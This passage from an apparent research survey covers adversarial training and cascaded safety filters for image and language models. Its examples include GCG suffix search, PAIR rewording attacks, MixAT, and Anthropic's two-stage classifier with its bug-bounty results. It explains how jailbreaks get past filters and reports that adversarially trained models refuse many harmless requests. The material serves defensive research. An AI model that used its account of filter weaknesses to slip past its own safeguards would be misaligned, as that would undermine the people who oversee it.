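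The penalty helped, but continuing to train on the old attacks helped more. Vijaykeerthy and colleagues had also mixed earlier attacks into each stage of their cascade. Training on the worst known attack for each image gave slightly better overall protection than the penalty with one attack per batch, in the same total time. The penalty is faster when a new attack appears, since the last update took 3.4 hours instead of 8.5.

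Training a network from scratch on the worst of all four attacks reached 37.44% but took 61 hours. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch also gave better results than fine-tuning, so sequential training mainly saves time.

An operator could freeze the first classifier, which preserves its protection against old attacks, and train a second one on the new attack. Whether the whole system keeps that protection depends on how it combines the two. If either classifier can block an input, an old attack still has to get past the first. If the system picks one of the two at random, an old attack that fools only the second now works half the time.

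## Text classifiers and staged safety filters

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make every pixel of an image slightly brighter or darker, but can only swap, add or remove whole tokens in text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. The gradient still shows which way to move a token's internal representation to raise the loss, but usually no real token has the resulting representation, so the attacker has to try many candidates.

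Text has no natural perturbation budget. Two requests can ask for the same thing without sharing a word, so researchers limit the type of change an attacker can make instead of its size. In a suffix attack, the attacker adds a short string of tokens, often gibberish, to the end of the text. In a rewording attack, a person or another language model rewrites the whole text.

Held-out robustness for image classifiers nearly always means robustness to a familiar kind of attack on new images. For text classifiers, it can also mean robustness to attack methods absent from training, or to attacks by people who did not help produce the training data. A classifier can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

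### An early attempt with human attackers

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a text classifier on attacks written mostly by people. A language model generated the next sentence of a story, and the classifier had to reject any sentence in which a character came to harm. The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 examples from amateur fiction, then on three rounds of attacks. In the first round, contractors wrote examples that fooled the classifier. In the second, a language model paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

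With the tool, contractors took 13 minutes on average to find a failure of the original classifier and 26 minutes to find one of the final classifier. Without it, they took 20 and 44 minutes. On 100,033 ordinary examples, 2,447 of them with injuries, every version of the classifier missed only two or three injuries, so testing on ordinary data could not have detected the improvement.

The examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones almost as often, so most of these weaknesses were old ones that training had not removed. The contractors mostly found borderline cases, but the researchers, using the same tool with different strategies, still found examples with obvious injuries. Redwood Research, the group behind the project, wrote later in 2022 that it had originally wanted a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell. The training fell well short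 of that goal, since it only doubled the time needed to find a failure.

### Searching over tokens or moving the embeddings

Much of the later work trains chat models to refuse harmful requests. This is close to training a classifier, because the model has to recognise such requests. A typical loss has three terms:

loss = −log p(refusal | attacked request) + log p(harmful answer | attacked request) − log p(good answer | ordinary request).

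Without the last term, the model can learn to refuse everything.

R2D2, a 2024 method by Mantas Mazeika and others, trains on suffixes made of real tokens. Its training attack, GCG, uses the gradient to shortlist token replacements, tries them on the model and keeps the best. CAT, introduced by Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), avoids this search. It runs ten PGD steps directly on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the model. The budget is between 5% and 10% of the size of an average embedding. The altered embeddings usually match no real text.

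R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes for each adversarial example, while CAT needs ten of each. Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAT reduces computation over a whole training run by a factor of 299. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT, although R2D2's batches were four times as large. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still identifies the computation needed to find strong prompts as the factor that limits training on real text.

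Robustness to altered embeddings carried over to real text, as CAT improved average robustness to three text attacks on every model tested. However, PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, still often succeeded on two of the models. The same fine-tuning without an attack did not improve robustness, so the training attack was necessary. A one-step training attack gave about as much robustness as a ten-step one, but reduced usefulness slightly more.

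The models had also partly learned the style of the training requests. They sometimes refused harmless requests worded like the harmful ones in training, and answered harmful requests worded differently. A test set of new requests in the same style would miss this problem.

### Attack methods left out of training

*MixAT* (2025) compares several training attacks on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 40 harmful requests that were not used in training. The "any" column counts a request as a failure if the model gave a harmful answer to the plain request or to at least one of six attacks. R2D2's cost is the figure reported by its designers.

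| Training attack | Suffix search | Rewordings | Any | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | – |
| Suffix search (R2D2) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | $192 |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 12.5% | 25.0% | 67.5% | $20 |
| Rewordings | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | $9 |
| Rewordings and embeddings (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some suffix search | 2.5% | 0.0% | 7.5% | $80 |

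The model trained on suffixes resisted every suffix attack on the new requests, and the one trained on rewordings resisted nearly every rewording, but each did badly against the other method. Most of the remaining held-out error is what the earlier breakdown called missed error, which comes from prompts that the training attack never tries. The gap between training and new data, which is large for images, seems much less important here.

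MixAT narrows this blind spot by combining two attacks that take little compute. In half of the batches, it rewords the request and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version. In the other half, it perturbs the embeddings of the original request. The advantage was larger on a model with 32 billion parameters, where at least one attack succeeded on 7.5% of requests with MixAT, compared with 82.5% with CAT. Adding some suffix search made the models even more robust, but training Zephyr-7B then took nearly eight times as long.

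Stored attacks did much worse than recomputed ones, as they had for pairs of image classifiers. When the researchers generated all of MixAT's training attacks on the original model, the share of requests with at least one successful attack doubled on Zephyr-7B, from 12.5% to 25%. On Llama3-8B it more than doubled, reaching 52.5%. (The table gives 15% instead of 12.5%, a difference of one request.)

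Part of the robustness comes from refusing more often. On 250 harmless requests designed to reveal excessive caution, the original Zephyr-7B complied with 98.8%, while the versions trained with MixAT, CAT and R2D2 complied with 74.0%, 50.0% and 33.6%. Llama3-8B trained with MixAT complied with only 40.0%.

With only 40 requests, smaller differences between methods are unreliable. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. *MixAT* tested the released models and reported 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT, which reverses the ranking.

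### Short training attacks and longer test attacks

The number of tokens added in a suffix attack acts as a kind of perturbation budget. Longer suffixes make the attack more powerful but take longer to compute. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on short suffixes protects against longer ones in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*.

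They first analysed a one-layer linear transformer that predicts a number from a series of worked examples, where the attacker can add M perturbed examples to the end of the series. Their bound on the robust error contains a term proportional to

(√M_test / M_train)⁴,

where M_train and M_test are the lengths of the attack in training and testing. If the test attack becomes four times as long, the trainer only has to double the training length to keep this term the same. This is an upper bound for a very simple model, so it suggests a relationship for real language models but does not prove one.

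The experimental results partly support this. Fu and colleagues trained five chat models on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of every suffix attack by at least 30% in all experiments. Training Vicuna-7B, one of the five models, took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes.

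When the test attack was the same as the training attack, its success rate correlated strongly with √M_test / M_train on all five models. With other suffix attacks, the correlation was often weak or absent, in some cases because training had already reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero.

Longer training suffixes did not help against PAIR, an attack that adds no suffix. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B was 84% without adversarial training, and 53%, 42% and 55% after training with suffixes of 5, 20 and 50 tokens. These rates come from 100 requests, so the differences between lengths may be mostly chance. Strengthening one attack method in training therefore does not seem to replace training on another.

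### Model size and the cost of defence

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on tasks that included spotting spam and judging whether an answer was harmless. In each round, they attacked the current model on 200 training examples, added the resulting attacks to a pool of those from earlier rounds, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data.

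Five rounds of adversarial training reduced the success rate of GCG attacks on held-out examples from over 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean examples usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to become robust.

Training on GCG also protected the classifiers against a weaker suffix attack, but training on random tokens did not protect them well against GCG. The smallest models still failed up to three quarters of the time, and larger models gained even less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* likewise found random tokens too weak as a training attack. With text, unlike in the BARRE experiment on images, the stronger training attack gave better held-out robustness. However, random tokens and GCG differ much more in strength than expected-loss PGD and ARC do.

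When Howe and colleagues moved the added string slightly from its position in training, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When they moved it much further, no model reliably resisted the attack.

They also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. At every model size, doubling the computation for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate, so the attacker had the advantage. This advantage shrank as models grew and might eventually disappear if the trend continues. Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust, and *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports similar results for chat models.

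### Anthropic's two-stage filter

The filter from Constitutional Classifiers++ checks conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version at Anthropic checked requests and answers separately, but a classifier can miss some harmful answers when it doesn't have the request as context. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that checks both together, then built two systems that use less compute, each with two stages.

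In the first of these, the second stage is a version of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned as a classifier. The first stage, a model that costs about a third as much to run, reads every exchange and passes on about 10%. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage costs as much as running the second on about 33, and the second runs on about 10, so the first stage accounts for about 77% (33/43) of the total cost.

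Both stages learned from synthetic conversations generated from written rules about which content is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues do not describe training the second stage on attacks against the first. Because the second stage sees only the conversations that the first flags, attacks that the first flags and the second misses would be more useful training examples for it.

The second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so an attack gets through if either stage misses it. If the first stage missed 2% of attacks and the second missed 5% of those it received, the system would miss 2% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.9%. The designers therefore set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests. That threshold may work less well on new attacks.

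Anthropic then offered people up to $35,000 to get past the filter. The table shows the number of serious failures. A failure was serious if one strategy got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Costs are relative to the earlier filter's.

| System | Serious failures | Attack queries | Refusals in ordinary use | Cost |
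|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| First two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The first two-stage system had almost the same failure rate per query as the single classifier and used less than a fifth of the compute. But rates based on so few failures are very uncertain. The production system failed once in 198,000 queries, and the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate includes the rates of all the other systems. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the two-stage systems.

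The choice of testers mattered, as it had for Ziegler and colleagues. Nobody in the paid programme found a strategy that got the first two-stage system to answer all eight questions in comparable detail, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The production system uses a much cheaper first stage called a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of the internal activations that the protected chat model has already produced, so it adds almost no cost. The probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final score for each of these is

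0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The decision to refuse no longer depends only on the second stage. A high probe score can make up for a classifier mistake, but an attack that lowers that score also makes a refusal less likely, even if the system still escalates the exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a combined probe and classifier on about 7,000 recorded attacks by people whose attempts were not used in training. The combination stopped more attacks than either part alone. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, which suggests that the probe's mistakes were more independent. Because the attacks were old, the test does not show how well the combination resists people who are trying to defeat both parts.

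### Defences combined across stages

A fast first stage can also make a filter less accurate. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a small cybersecurity model that can judge a request in a single pass or, more slowly, by generating text. A gate sends only uncertain cases to the slower mode. On a fixed set of requests, the fast mode caught 88.9% of attempts to get past a model's safeguards, with a false alarm rate of 6.7%. The slow mode caught 96.6%, with a false alarm rate of 14.3%. Using the two in sequence took less time than the slow mode alone, but caught only 94.4% of attempts and raised the false alarm rate slightly, to 14.8%.

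Filters that can each block a request should do better, because an attack has to get past all of them. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks and 15 existing defences. Some defences filter the request, some modify it (for example, by adding a safety reminder), and some filter the answer. The table gives the average reduction in attack success on two older chat models and the change in answer quality on three others.

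| Defence | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single filter | 79.9% | −9.6% | – |
| Two request filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | none |
| Two request and two answer filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Two request filters, a reminder and three answer filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |

The filters' failures overlapped. In the third row, the two request filters alone left 17.7% of the original attack success, and the two answer filters alone left 16.3%. If the two pairs had failed independently, together they would have left about 0.177 × 0.163 = 2.9%, but they left 5.4%. The filters' designers had trained them separately, and Luo and Han did not train any filter to cover another's failures, so the experiment does not show how much such training could reduce the overlap.

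The results held on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with mostly new requests. The largest combination reduced attack success by 100% and 96.3%, respectively, but wrongly refused about 8% of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious. The pair of request filters reduced attack success by 90.4% and 84.8% and wrongly refused only 1.2% of those harmless requests.

However, the attack methods were not new. Luo and Han had chosen five of them because they worked against unprotected models, and none was adapted to the filters. Each attack was also limited to a single message. An attacker who knew about the filters could search for a prompt that gets past all of them at once, so these reductions are upper limits on the protection the combinations provide.
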